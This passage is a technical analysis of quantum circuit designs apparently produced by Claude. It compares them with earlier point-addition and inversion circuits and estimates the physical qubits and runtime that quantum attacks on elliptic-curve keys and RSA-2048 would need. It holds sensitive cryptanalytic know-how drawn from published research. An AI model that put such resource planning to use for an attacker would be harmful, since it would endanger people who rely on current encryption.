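Precision affects the gate count less regularly. In the table-based circuit for the Gaussian function, allowing four times the error would halve the number of intervals and lower the gate count by about 30 percent. In a circuit that mostly multiplies, allowing the same increase in error removes two bits from each number, which saves about 20 percent of the gates at 20 bits. A modest difference in accuracy therefore matters little to a 39-fold gain, but it could easily determine which of two good circuits uses fewer gates. For instance, Sharma and Lau's 28 percent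 improvement on the HHL angle is meaningful only because both circuits met the same specification.

The cleanest way to compare two circuits is to run both through the same evaluator, so that the same tests and counting rules apply to each. The evaluator needs the earlier circuit as code or a full gate list. If the earlier paper gives only a formula or a description, someone has to rebuild the circuit, and a careless reconstruction makes the new design look better than it is. The people who rebuild it usually have a new design to promote. Publishing the reconstruction lets the original designers object to it or improve it.

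Other projects suggest that gains tend to be smaller when more work has gone into the baseline. The ecdsa.fail contest started from a circuit that Google's specialists had just optimized, and the entrants only halved its Toffoli count. Shirobokov and colleagues report a factor of 290 for the arcsine, but at most 2.57 for parallel search, whose basic quantum method theorists have studied closely since the 1990s. On this evidence, the Reed–Solomon result is the most impressive of the four in the table, even though its factor of about 12 is the smallest.

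### From a component to a whole algorithm

Improving one component of an algorithm leaves the rest unchanged, so the whole algorithm improves by less than the component does. Suppose an algorithm uses 100 million Toffoli gates, 60 million of them in a component that Claude has redesigned. If the redesign cuts that 60 million by a factor of 12, the component uses 5 million. The other 40 million gates remain, so the total falls to 45 million, about 2.2 times fewer than before.

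In general, if a component accounts for a fraction f of the total and improves by a factor s, the whole improves by

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. For the factors in the study, it gives:

| Improvement in the component | Component is 60% of the total | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.8× | 3.1× | 3.9× |
| 12× | 2.2× | 5.7× | 10.8× |
| 32× | 2.4× | 7.8× | 24× |
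| 9,100× | 2.5× | 10× | 99× |

If a component accounts for 60 percent of the work, improving it can reduce the total by at most a factor of 2.5, because the other 40 percent remains. Going from a 12-fold to a 9,100-fold improvement in that component raises the overall gain only from about 2.2-fold to 2.5-fold. The larger factors make much difference to the user only when the component's share is very high. The subroutines in the study often have large shares, but a successful redesign reduces a component's share, so the next improvement to it helps less.

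Unlike the Toffoli count, an algorithm's qubit count is the peak across its steps, not the sum. Suppose the redesigned component used to set that peak at 5,000 qubits, and the next-largest step needs 4,000. Shrinking the component tenfold, to 500 qubits, lowers the algorithm's peak only to 4,000, a factor of 1.25. Suppose the component also made up 60 percent of the algorithm's Toffoli count, and its own Toffoli count fell 12-fold. The product of qubits and Toffoli gates would then fall by a factor of 120 for the component but only 2.8 for the whole algorithm.

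The Google results show a similar gap. The complete simulations by Shirobokov and colleagues improved by factors of 12 for fusion, 8 for photochemistry and 2.5 for drug metabolism, compared with 290 for the arcsine. The simulations are separate problems with their own baselines, so they don't directly measure how much of the arcsine gain remains in a full algorithm, but they give a better idea of what users of complete programs can expect. News coverage can blur this distinction. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper*, correctly identifies the routine as the arcsine, but the headline applies the factor of 290 to quantum algorithms in general.

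The redesigned Reed–Solomon decoder's effect on the whole algorithm can be roughly estimated. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* put a full run of DQI, on a problem out of reach for classical computers, at about 5.72 million Toffoli gates. If the baseline decoder's 5.1 million gates are for a problem of the same size, the decoder accounted for 89 percent of that total. Replacing them with 440,000 would bring the full run down to about 1.06 million gates, a 5.4-fold reduction. The 620,000 gates outside the decoder would then make up most of the total, so even a decoder that needed no Toffoli gates would cut the remaining 1.06 million by less than half.

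## Why does the elliptic-curve task have no single improvement factor?

The size of the improvement depends on which earlier circuit serves as the baseline. Specialists had already published several good circuits for elliptic-curve point addition, some built to save qubits and others to save gates. Claude's best-documented circuit for this task has 17 times fewer Toffoli gates than one earlier design and about twice as many as another.

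### Adding two points

The quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography is a version of Shor's algorithm. A public key P is a known point G added to itself k times, where k is the private key. The algorithm computes uG + vP for a superposition of numbers u and v. Since P = kG, the result is (u + kv)G, which stays the same if v goes up by 1 and u goes down by k. Interference reveals this pattern, which gives k.

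Nearly all the work is in computing uG + vP, which takes a series of point additions. For an attack that handles 16 bits at a time, *ECDSA.Fail* describes shortcuts at the start and end that reduce the number of additions from 32 to 28.

To add a point A = (x_A, y_A) to a point R = (x_R, y_R), the circuit first finds the slope of the line through them:

λ = (y_R − y_A) / (x_R − x_A)

The new coordinates are then

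x = λ² − x_R − x_A and y = λ(x_A − x) − y_A.

All of this arithmetic wraps around at a fixed prime number, so dividing means multiplying by a modular inverse. As a small example, take the curve y² = x³ + 3 modulo 7 and add A = (1, 5) to R = (4, 2). The x-coordinates differ by 3, and the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, so the circuit divides by 3 by multiplying by 5. It can do the whole addition in the two registers that hold R:

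| Step | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Start with R | 4 | 2 |
| Subtract A's coordinates | 3 | 4 |
| Divide Y by X | 3 | 6 |
| Add 3 × x_A to X | 6 | 6 |
| Subtract Y² from X | 5 | 6 |
| Multiply Y by X | 5 | 2 |
| Subtract y_A from Y, and replace X with x_A − X | 3 | 4 |

The answer is (3, 4), which lies on the curve because 4² and 3³ + 3 both leave a remainder of 2.

The division is the hard step. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes roughly 130,000 Toffoli gates. An inversion takes hundreds of rounds, each with several additions or subtractions of long numbers. At an assumed 1,000 gates per round, 533 rounds use about 530,000 gates, and running them backwards to clear the workspace doubles that.

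The later multiplication is almost as demanding because it overwrites Y. A reversible circuit can do this only if the old Y is recoverable, and recovering it would mean dividing by X. Efficient designs therefore run the inversion circuitry twice per point addition, once to find the slope and once to erase it.

### How divsteps finds an inverse

Divsteps finds inverses by repeatedly shrinking a pair of numbers. It is in everyday use in libsecp256k1, a software library for the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. The library's modular inversion is based on Bernstein and Yang's paper.

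The method starts with f equal to the modulus, g equal to the number to invert, and a counter δ, which is 1 in the basic version. Each round takes one of three branches:

- **Halve.** If g is even, g becomes g/2 and δ rises by 1.
- **Add.** If g is odd and δ is 0 or less, g becomes (g + f)/2 and δ rises by 1.
- **Exchange.** If g is odd and δ is positive, the old g becomes the new f, the new g is (g − f)/2 using the old values, and δ becomes 1 − δ.

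Alongside f and g, the method keeps two multipliers, which give f and g as multiples of the original number. They go through the same operations as f and g, but modulo 7, where halving means multiplying by 4. Inverting 3 modulo 7 takes five rounds:

| Round | Branch | δ | f | g | Multiplier of f | Multiplier of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Exchange | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
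| 2 | Halve | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Exchange | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Halve | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Exchange | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last row gives −1 = 2 × 3 modulo 7. Negating both sides gives 1 = −2 × 3, and −2 equals 5 modulo 7, so the inverse of 3 is 5.

### Recovering the branches

The numbers left after a round don't always show which branch led there, so a circuit can't simply retrace its steps. After round 1 in the example, δ is 0, f is 3 and g is −2. Three different states lead to those values:

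| Previous δ | Previous f | Previous g | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | Exchange |
| −1 | 3 | −4 | Halve |
| −1 | 3 | −7 | Add |

Recording each branch as the circuit takes it would solve the problem, but the record would need more qubits than Claude's entire circuit uses. The record has to stay in qubits because different terms of the superposition take different branches, and measuring the record would destroy the superposition. At two qubits per round, 533 rounds would need 1,066 qubits.

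Much of that record is redundant. The starting f is always the same, so the 256-bit input determines every branch, and the full list can't contain more than 256 bits of information. Some branches can easily be worked out from δ, so a circuit doesn't need to store them. For example, if δ is 2 or more after a round, the branch must have been "halve", because "exchange" leaves δ at 0 or below and "add" leaves it at 1 or below.

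That rule settles only some cases. Claude's algebraic formula covers more, but applying it takes gates. For instance, if recovering one branch required comparing two 256-bit numbers, it would take about 256 Toffoli gates, or about 136,000 over 533 rounds. Storing some branches can therefore be better.

Other designers dealt with the same problem differently. The best circuit in the ecdsa.fail contest at the paper's cutoff in July uses a related inversion method and keeps a full record, but compresses it. Each step has only five possible outcomes, so three steps have 125, which fit in seven qubits instead of nine. This reduces the record from 783 qubits to 609. A later entry uses 704 simpler rounds and stores one qubit for each. It needs 171 more qubits than the circuit it replaced, but about 26 percent fewer Toffoli gates.

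The contest's narrowest circuits save space by keeping no such record. They store the growing multipliers in the space freed by the shrinking numbers. One circuit got down to 825 qubits this way, using about 489 million Toffoli gates.

### Three designs on a frontier

林 reports that one of Claude's new designs uses 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits. Two earlier circuits differ from it in opposite directions. The first, from Luo and colleagues' *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026), needs 835 qubits, according to *ECDSA.Fail*. The second is the one with fewer gates of the two circuits that the researcher André Schrottenloher published in June 2026.

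| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | About 68 million (inferred below) | About 57 billion |
| Claude | 935 | 4.0 million | 3.7 billion |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.7 billion |

Antipov reports that Claude's circuit needs 12 percent more qubits but 17 times fewer gates than the most compact earlier design. The 12 percent matches the 835-qubit circuit, and multiplying Claude's gate count by 17 gives the 68 million in the table.

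Claude's circuit uses fewer gates but more qubits than Luo and colleagues', and fewer qubits but more gates than Schrottenloher's. None of the three beats another on both measures, so they form a trade-off frontier, also called a Pareto frontier. A circuit is on the frontier if no known circuit is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

The number of gates added per qubit saved varies greatly along the frontier. Going from Schrottenloher's circuit to Claude's saves 511 qubits and adds about 2.1 million gates, or 4,200 gates per qubit saved. Going from Claude's to Luo and colleagues' saves another 100 qubits but adds about 640,000 gates for each one. Someone with a machine of 900 logical qubits would have to accept those extra gates, since Claude's 935-qubit circuit wouldn't fit.

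Combined cost puts the three in order, but the resulting factor still depends on the reference. With two of the contest's circuits added, the comparison looks like this:

| Reference circuit | Claude's Toffoli count | Claude's qubit count | Claude's combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, 825 qubits | 122 times lower | 13% higher | 108 times lower |
| Luo and colleagues | 17 times lower | 12% higher | 15 times lower |
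| Schrottenloher | 2.2 times as high | 35% lower | 1.4 times as high |
| Contest, 1,321 qubits | 4.2 times as high | 29% lower | 3 times as high |

The same circuit can count as a hundredfold improvement or a threefold step backwards, depending on which design it is compared with. 林 reports that the repository's task document sets no single baseline for this reason, and instead lists some designs with fewer gates and more qubits and others with more gates and fewer qubits.

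The 935-qubit circuit is also one of a family of divsteps designs by Claude. Comparing only this version with Schrottenloher's circuit could understate the architecture's efficiency, because another version might have lower combined resource use.

### What the new architecture added

A better way to judge the circuit is to look at the designs nearest to it. At the July cutoff, the contest's frontier had a conspicuous gap:

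| Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|
| 828 | 448 million |
| 948 | 55 million |
| 980 | 29 million |
| 1,133 | 1.46 million |
| 1,151 | 1.30 million |

The gate count falls by a factor of 20 between 980 and 1,133 qubits. The circuits on either side of this drop use different inversion methods. *ECDSA.Fail* suggests that the drop might reflect this difference, not a fundamental limit on how few qubits an efficient circuit can use, and that an undiscovered construction could make it more gradual.

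Claude's circuit uses 13 fewer qubits than the 948-qubit circuit and about one-fourteenth as many gates. It also beats the 980-qubit circuit on both counts. Compared with the 1,133-qubit circuit, it uses 17 percent fewer qubits but 2.7 times as many gates. These comparisons are good evidence for the more modest claim that Gu and colleagues make for the eighth task, that the new architecture "substantially improves the Toffoli–qubit trade-off for modular inversion".

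But Claude's circuit may already be off the frontier. On 14 October, a day before the preprint's date, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described a point-addition circuit with 893 qubits. Its Toffoli count is within a limit that Google had published for its own secret circuits. Google gave two limits, 2.7 million and 2.1 million gates, both well below Claude's 4.0 million. On the raw counts, the 893-qubit circuit needs at least 4 percent fewer qubits and 33 percent fewer gates than Claude's 935-qubit version.

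### Do the circuits do the same job?

That ranking appears to hold after adjusting for a difference in the task. The contest supplies the second point, A, as ordinary classical data, but an attack that handles 16 bits at a time has to select A from a table in superposition. When the contest's researchers adapted their July circuit to do this, it needed 11 more qubits and about 385,000 more Toffoli gates. Adding the same amounts to the 893-qubit circuit would give 904 qubits and at most 3.1 million Toffoli gates, both still below the figures for Claude's circuit.

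The choice of curve also affects the comparison. The contest uses Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, whose prime modulus is 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977. Because this prime is close to a power of 2, a circuit can reduce a large result modulo the prime with a few shifts and additions. Designs that work for any 256-bit modulus can't rely on this shortcut, so a fair comparison needs the same curve or an adjustment for the difference.

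Claude's circuit has a clearer advantage in accuracy over at least some of its rivals. Claude's task allows at most 20 failures in 100,000 random inputs. When the contest's researchers ran their July circuit on 100,000 independent inputs, about 192 runs (0.192 percent) failed, so it would have failed Claude's test.

The circuit had nevertheless passed the contest's official test of 9,024 inputs without an error. At that failure rate, it would have about a one in 34 million chance of passing a random set of that size. But the contest generates each test set from the circuit's code, and entrants may add pairs of gates that cancel out. Adding a pair doesn't change what the circuit computes or its Toffoli count, but it produces a new test set, so entrants can search automatically for a set on which their circuit makes no mistakes. *ECDSA.Fail* describes this practice and uses the independent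 runs to correct for it.

Meeting Claude's stricter error limit would probably add gates to the contest circuits, but probably not many. In the July design, increasing the number of inversion steps from 258 to 261 cut one kind of failure from about 0.028 percent of inputs to 0.003 percent. Other shortcuts in the circuit, such as shortened carries, also cause errors, and fixing those would take more gates. Even so, the stricter limit is unlikely to explain why Claude's circuit has three times as many Toffoli gates as the July one.

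### Seven tasks or eight?

The preprint's abstract separates the elliptic-curve task from the seven in which both counts fell.

Anthropic blurs this distinction in the summary at the top of its post, where it introduces eight circuit specifications and says that Claude found designs that "improve on the best published circuits", without setting the elliptic-curve task apart. A reader could easily conclude that Claude beat the earlier circuits outright on all eight. The wording is defensible if a better trade-off counts as an improvement, but for this task it does not mean that Claude's designs use both fewer gates and fewer qubits than every earlier circuit.

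The first paragraph of Antipov's article accurately reports both the 17-fold reduction in gates and the 12 percent increase in qubits. According to its headline, however, Claude reduced the computation needed to break cryptography by a factor of 17. That is nearly right relative to an attack built on Luo and colleagues' circuit, but each of the 28 additions also needs about 200,000 Toffoli gates for table lookups, which would bring the reduction for the whole series to about 16-fold.

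Attackers already had circuits with far fewer gates, though. Including lookups, the contest's adapted circuit takes about 1.7 million Toffoli gates per addition, and Claude's takes about 4.2 million. An attacker with 1,162 logical qubits would therefore need about 2.5 times as many Toffoli gates with Claude's circuit as with one that was public before the preprint appeared.

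## How do the counts translate into a real machine?

Researchers have to assume a hardware error rate, an error-correcting code and a clock speed to turn logical counts into physical qubits and hours. The example below uses Claude's 935-qubit circuit for point addition, which has 4,006,673 Toffoli gates, to show how much the results depend on each assumption. An attack on a 256-bit key runs point addition about 28 times, so the example covers 28 runs, or 112 million Toffoli gates. It leaves out the table lookups, which would add about 5 percent.

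### From an error budget to a code distance

The calculation starts with an acceptable failure rate for the attack. An attacker can recognise a wrong key and try again, so suppose hardware errors are allowed to ruin 10 percent of attempts. Half of that allowance goes to errors in stored qubits and half to faulty magic states.

Next, assume a superconducting machine that completes a round of error checking every microsecond and a Toffoli gate every 10 microseconds. The attack then lasts 1.1 billion rounds. With 935 logical qubits at risk in each round, a stored qubit has about 1.05 trillion chances to fail, and a 5 percent budget allows each a probability of at most

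0.05 / (1.05 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Physical gates typically fail about once in a thousand operations, so the code has to close a gap of more than ten orders of magnitude. For the surface code, Zhou, Duckering and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Analysis of Low-Overhead Transversal Architectures for Reconfigurable Atom Arrays*, use a standard formula for the chance that a stored logical qubit fails in one round:

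p = 0.1 / Λ^((d+1)/2)

Here d is the code distance, and Λ is the code's threshold divided by the machine's physical error rate. The threshold is the physical error rate below which a larger code gives better protection. With a threshold of 1 percent and an error rate of 0.1 percent, Λ is 10, so raising d by 2 makes failures ten times rarer. A patch uses d² physical qubits to hold the data and d² − 1 to check it.

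| Code distance | Failure per qubit per round | Storage failure during the attack | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Total for 935 logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10⁻¹² | 65% | 881 | 824,000 |
| 23 | 10⁻¹³ | 10% | 1,057 | 988,000 |
| 25 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1% | 1,249 | 1.17 million |
| 27 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.1% | 1,457 | 1.36 million |

Distance 25 is the smallest that meets the budget, and it takes about 1.2 million physical qubits just to hold the circuit's data.

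That total is very sensitive to the hardware's error rate. If physical operations failed 0.2 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, the same formula would give distance 35 and 2.3 million qubits. At 0.01 percent, it would give distance 13 and 315,000 qubits.

Reducing the number of Toffoli gates can also save some physical qubits, because a shorter computation gives stored qubits fewer chances to fail and so can use a lower code distance. Halving the gate count often saves no qubits. Cutting it tenfold lowers the distance by only 2, which saves 15 percent of the physical qubits if the distance starts at 25.

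### Magic states and routing

The other 5 percent of the error budget, spread over 112 million Toffoli gates, allows about 4.5 faulty magic states in 10 billion. Zhou and colleagues make each CCZ state, which supplies one Toffoli gate, from eight T states. If each T state has error rate p, the CCZ state has an error rate of about 28p², so p can be as high as 4 in a million. Their problem uses 3 billion CCZ gates, 27 times as many, but it only needs T states with an error rate about five times lower, because the CCZ error rate depends on the square of p.

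The machine also has to make CCZ states fast enough. At distance 25, the factory that Gidney and Fowler designed would occupy about 90,000 physical qubits and deliver one CCZ state every 138 microseconds. Supplying one every 10 microseconds would take 14 factories, or 1.26 million qubits, more than the data itself would occupy.

Newer methods shrink this drastically. Babbush and colleagues assume that a good enough T state takes 50,000 qubit-rounds (physical qubits multiplied by the number of rounds they are busy). At four T states per Toffoli gate and ten rounds between gates, that comes to 20,000 qubits. Magic states therefore take up half the machine or 2 percent of it, depending on which production method the designer trusts.

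Logical qubits that are far apart also need free space between them to interact. If there is one free patch for every two that hold data, this routing space adds 584,000 physical qubits, for a total of about 1.8 million with the newer magic-state method.

Babbush and colleagues get a much lower figure for larger circuits. They estimate that attacks using 1,200 or 1,450 logical qubits would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits at the same error rate of 0.1 percent. They save space by storing idle logical qubits in a denser arrangement of the surface code, which brings the average to about 400 physical qubits per logical qubit or less. At that ratio, Claude's circuit would need roughly 390,000 physical qubits.

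### Running time

After a measurement, a classical program called a decoder works out which errors probably occurred, and the control system then chooses the next operation. The time this takes is the reaction time. If each Toffoli gate depends on the result of the one before, the machine can perform only one per reaction time.

For superconducting qubits, a common assumption is 10 microseconds per Toffoli gate. At that rate, Claude's circuit for one addition would take 40 seconds, and all 28 additions would take 19 minutes. Babbush and colleagues allow 50 percent more time per gate, which would raise those times to 60 seconds and 28 minutes. For a neutral-atom machine, Zhou and colleagues allow 500 microseconds for measurement and 500 for decoding, or one millisecond per Toffoli gate. One addition would then take 67 minutes, and all 28 would take 31 hours.

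In many surface-code designs, a logical operation lasts about d rounds, or 25 microseconds in the superconducting example, so keeping up even this pace requires successive parts of the computation to overlap, which takes extra qubits. A machine that uses atoms can move them to line up two logical qubits and apply a gate to all their physical qubits at once. The gate then takes about one round instead of d, which is the main reason Zhou and colleagues' estimated runtime is almost 50 times shorter than earlier estimates under similar assumptions.

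A machine with a slower clock also needs more qubits to supply magic states at the same rate. Babbush and colleagues calculate that producing half a million T states per second would take 25,000 physical qubits with 1-microsecond rounds, but 2.5 million with 100-microsecond rounds. The owner of a slow machine would probably run the algorithm more slowly instead of adding those qubits.

### How the total changes with the architecture

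Most published estimates are for the 256-bit elliptic-curve attack or for factoring 2,048-bit numbers, which would break a cipher called RSA-2048. Factoring needs more gates, so the times for the two tasks are not directly comparable.

Zhou and colleagues, at QuEra and Harvard, estimate that factoring would take 19 million atoms and 5.6 days. They use the surface code at distance 27 and up to 192 magic-state factories.

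High-rate codes need far fewer physical qubits because they store many logical qubits in one block, using connections between distant physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes codes that store about 30 logical qubits per 100 data qubits. With these, the elliptic-curve attack would fit on 10,000 to 26,000 atoms. The fastest version takes about 10 days, assuming 1-millisecond rounds, and the slowest takes roughly a hundred times as long.

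The difficulty is operating on one logical qubit without disturbing the others in its block. In Cain and colleagues' simplest scheme, the machine performs Toffoli gates one at a time, and each takes about 4d rounds. At distance 20, that is 80 milliseconds per gate, so Claude's circuit would take 3.7 days instead of 67 minutes, and 28 additions would take more than three months.

The 1-millisecond round is optimistic for atoms. *High-rate qLDPC processors* (Bhardwaj, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Cain and colleagues' paper, gives calculated round times of 5 to 23 milliseconds for its codes, depending on the code and the equipment for moving atoms. The largest of these codes stores 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits, compared with 112,320 for surface codes of the same distance. Five blocks of this code would hold Claude's circuit in 8,775 physical qubits, including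 error-checking qubits but not those for gates and magic states.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' design can perform many logical operations in parallel to offset the slow rounds. But they point out that speed cannot make up for too many errors. In simulations of a smaller code, they saw two logical failures in 15 billion operations, so they rate that code for about 10 billion operations. Cain and colleagues put the number of magic-state operations per Toffoli gate at four to seven. At that rate, Claude's 28 additions would use 450 to 790 million magic-state operations, not counting Clifford gates and distillation.

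Fast hardware can use high-rate codes too, if engineers can build the long-range connections. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, estimate that factoring would take fewer than 100,000 physical qubits with 1-microsecond rounds and a 10-microsecond reaction time. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) gives a similar figure for atoms, down from about a million qubits, but warns that the change would probably add a lot of time.

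A third approach changes the qubit. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that stores 0 and 1 in two opposite phases of an electromagnetic field. This makes accidental flips between 0 and 1 (bit flips) extremely rare, so the code mainly has to correct phase errors. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, most of them at the company Alice & Bob, estimate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) that the elliptic-curve attack would take about an hour and 29,588 cat qubits. They assume a phase-error rate of 0.05 percent and no bit flips, which for their factoring run amounts to an average of about 100 years between flips. If flips came about once an hour, factoring would need around 45,000 cat qubits instead of 22,593.

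| Estimate | Hardware | Task | Round and reaction time | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Neutral atoms, surface code | RSA-2048 | 1 ms, 1 ms | 19 million | 5.6 days |
| Webster and colleagues | Fast qubits, high-rate code | RSA-2048 | 1 µs, 10 µs | Under 100,000 | – |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | RSA-2048 | 1 µs, 10 µs | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
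| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting, surface code | 256-bit curve | 1 µs, 10 µs | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | 256-bit curve | 1 µs, 10 µs | 29,588 | 1 hour |
| Cain and colleagues | Neutral atoms, high-rate code | 256-bit curve | 1 ms rounds | 10,000–26,000 | 10 days at the fastest |

For the elliptic-curve attack, the qubit totals differ by a factor of up to 50 and the times by a factor of hundreds, although the logical circuits are broadly similar in size. Most of the difference comes from the hardware and the code.

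Pappalardo and colleagues worked out where each physical qubit goes, and when, only for factoring, so those figures are firmer than the rest. They warn that multiplying the number of logical qubits by an average ratio, as in the distance-25 example above, does not accurately account for routing. Their elliptic-curve figures reuse operations designed for factoring, so they treat these figures as rough upper bounds.

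### When fewer Toffoli gates save no time

If a machine can perform many Toffoli gates at once, its running time depends on the number of layers of gates, not the total number of gates. A 2,048-bit Cuccaro adder performs about 4,096 Toffoli gates in sequence, which takes 4.1 seconds at 1 millisecond each. Zhou and colleagues use extra Toffoli gates to save time. They split the number into 96-bit segments that the machine adds in parallel, with 43 extra bits per segment to absorb carries. Each segment needs about 2 × 139 = 278 Toffoli gates, so the whole addition takes 0.28 seconds. The padding raises the Toffoli count by about 45 percent and cuts the time by a factor of 15. The Claude search would have penalised this change, because its score ignores depth.

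They also chose the Cuccaro adder over Gidney's, which uses half as many Toffoli gates. The Cuccaro adder needs less space and uses magic states at a steadier rate. Gidney's adder needs all its magic states while it computes the carries and none while it clears them, so factories big enough for the first half would sit idle in the second.

*Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, an attack designed for qubits on a flat grid, as in many superconducting machines. (The lead author, Quan Gu of Tsinghua University, is not the Andi Gu who led the Claude project.) The attack uses 4,352 logical qubits and 1.33 billion Toffoli gates, 12 times as many gates as the 28 runs of Claude's circuit use. But those gates fit into 10.9 million layers, an average of 122 per layer. At 10 microseconds per layer,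 the attack would take under two minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the 28 runs of Claude's circuit if their gates ran one at a time.

The extra speed requires a much larger machine. At Babbush and colleagues' rate for T states, supplying 12 million Toffoli gates per second would occupy about 2.4 million physical qubits, and the logical qubits would take another 5.4 million at distance 25. The Tsinghua design has a far worse combined cost than Claude's, but it could still be the better choice for an attacker with a large budget and a deadline.

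Lookup tables impose a different limit. Zhou and colleagues found that shortening the reaction time speeds up their factoring run only up to a point, because copying table entries into registers takes so many CNOT gates. Removing Toffoli gates from the part of a lookup that selects the entry would not reduce the number of these CNOT gates.

On the cat-qubit machine, by contrast, saving Toffoli gates should save time almost in proportion. At about 58 million gates in an hour, each gate takes 62 microseconds, which is six times the reaction time. A single factory takes 21 microseconds to make each magic state. The design uses few qubits partly because it does little in parallel.

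### When fewer logical qubits save little space

Data registers are only part of a machine. In Zhou and colleagues' factoring design, magic-state factories use the most space during additions, and the qubits that copy table entries use the most during lookups. Only 4 to 6 million of the 19 million physical qubits hold idle data, so storing that data ten times as densely would shrink the machine by about 20 percent.

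High-rate codes come in blocks of fixed size, so a small reduction in logical qubits may not shrink the memory. Cain and colleagues choose between a block of 4,350 data qubits that stores 1,224 logical qubits and one of 5,278 that stores 1,480. Claude's circuit uses 935 logical qubits and the attack by Babbush and colleagues uses 1,200, so both would go in the smaller block and need the same amount of memory.

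Even with surface codes, a modest reduction may not matter much to an engineer. Babbush and colleagues see no meaningful difficulty in going from 1,200 logical qubits to 1,450.

### Which savings should carry over?

The Hermitian-code decoder's gain is too large for any of these effects to cancel. At distance 25, going from 190,000 logical qubits to 2,400 would cut the number of physical qubits from 237 million to 3 million. The reduction should be even greater in practice, because the old decoder also runs longer and would need a stronger code. If running time scales with the Toffoli count, the old decoder has about 9,100 times as many chances of a storage error, so it needs a distance of about 33. It would then use more than 400 million physical qubits, and the reduction would grow from 79-fold to nearly 140-fold. With Bhardwaj and colleagues' largest code, the same change in logical qubits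 would reduce the number of blocks from 975 to 13.

The Reed–Solomon decoder's 12-fold reduction in Toffoli gates should also mean a 12-fold reduction in magic states, because both versions would need about the same number of magic states per Toffoli gate on any one machine, however the gates are scheduled. The reduction in running time is less certain. At one Toffoli gate every 10 microseconds, the decoder would take 4.4 seconds instead of 51. On a machine with many factories, the comparison would depend on how many layers each version has, and the score did not reward Claude for reducing them.

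The combined score fell by a factor of 39 for the Gaussian function and 32 for the HHL angle. Some of that gain could disappear on a real machine if the new circuits rely heavily on lookup tables or on moving data between registers, because the score did not count the CNOT gates in the tables or the data movement. Only an unusually unfavourable machine would cancel the whole gain. A 28 percent difference, like the one between Sharma and Lau's HHL circuit and Claude's, could easily reverse.

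The elliptic-curve result depends the most on the machine. Suppose an attacker replaces Schrottenloher's 1,446-qubit circuit with Claude's, which has 511 fewer logical qubits and about twice as many Toffoli gates. If the machine performs those gates one at a time, the attack takes about twice as long on all three of these designs, but the space saved varies enormously:

| Machine | Physical qubits saved |
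|---|---|
| Surface code at distance 25 | 638,000 of 1.8 million, counting data only |
| Cat qubits | At most about 10,000 of 30,000 |
| Atoms with Cain and colleagues' codes | About 900 of roughly 12,000 |

The cat-qubit figure assumes that the whole machine shrinks in proportion to its logical qubits, but the factories and routing would not. On the atomic machine, the saving could vanish, because a run that lasts twice as long may need the larger block's better protection against errors. Schrottenloher's circuit is almost certainly the better choice for that machine. Claude's circuit makes the most sense on a surface-code machine with room for 935 logical qubits but not 1,446.

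## What does it mean that no circuit has been run on hardware?

No existing quantum computer has 935 logical qubits, and the study's results don't include a run on a smaller one. 林 describes the results as circuit designs and resource estimates, not a hardware test. The preprint's abstract mentions no experiment on a quantum computer, only an evaluator that "verifies and scores" the circuits. Gu and colleagues write in their introduction that testing a general circuit directly can require "fully operational large-scale quantum processors", which nobody has.

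The missing run weakens some claims about the circuits much more than others.

### Which claims would a hardware run test?

| Claim | How to check it today | What a run on a quantum computer would add |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit computes the right function | Tests on an ordinary computer, and proofs | Little, because noise hides rare mistakes |
| It uses the stated number of gates and qubits | Count them | Nothing |
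| It would take a certain time and number of physical qubits on a certain machine | Engineering estimates | A direct measurement |
| The application is useful | Comparison with the best classical methods | Some evidence, if the whole algorithm runs |

Current quantum computers are poorly suited to finding mistakes in a circuit's design. Nelson, Landahl and Baczewski (2026), in *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition*, measured how often small adders fail on Helios, a Quantinuum machine whose qubits are charged atoms. Without any encoding, a one-bit adder with two Toffoli gates gave a wrong result in about 0.35 percent of runs. The rules for Claude's point addition allow failures in 0.02 percent of runs. Noise that causes 17 times as many failures would hide a design flaw at that level, and the noise would be far worse in a circuit with four million Toffoli gates.

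Even a perfect quantum computer would be a slow way to test the design. One point addition is estimated to take 40 seconds on a superconducting machine, so 100,000 test runs would take 46 days, while an ordinary processor should need minutes at most. The readouts would also not reveal wrong phases, which would require separate experiments with superpositions.

A hardware run would be far more informative about time and physical qubits. It would replace assumptions about magic states, routing and reaction time with measurements.

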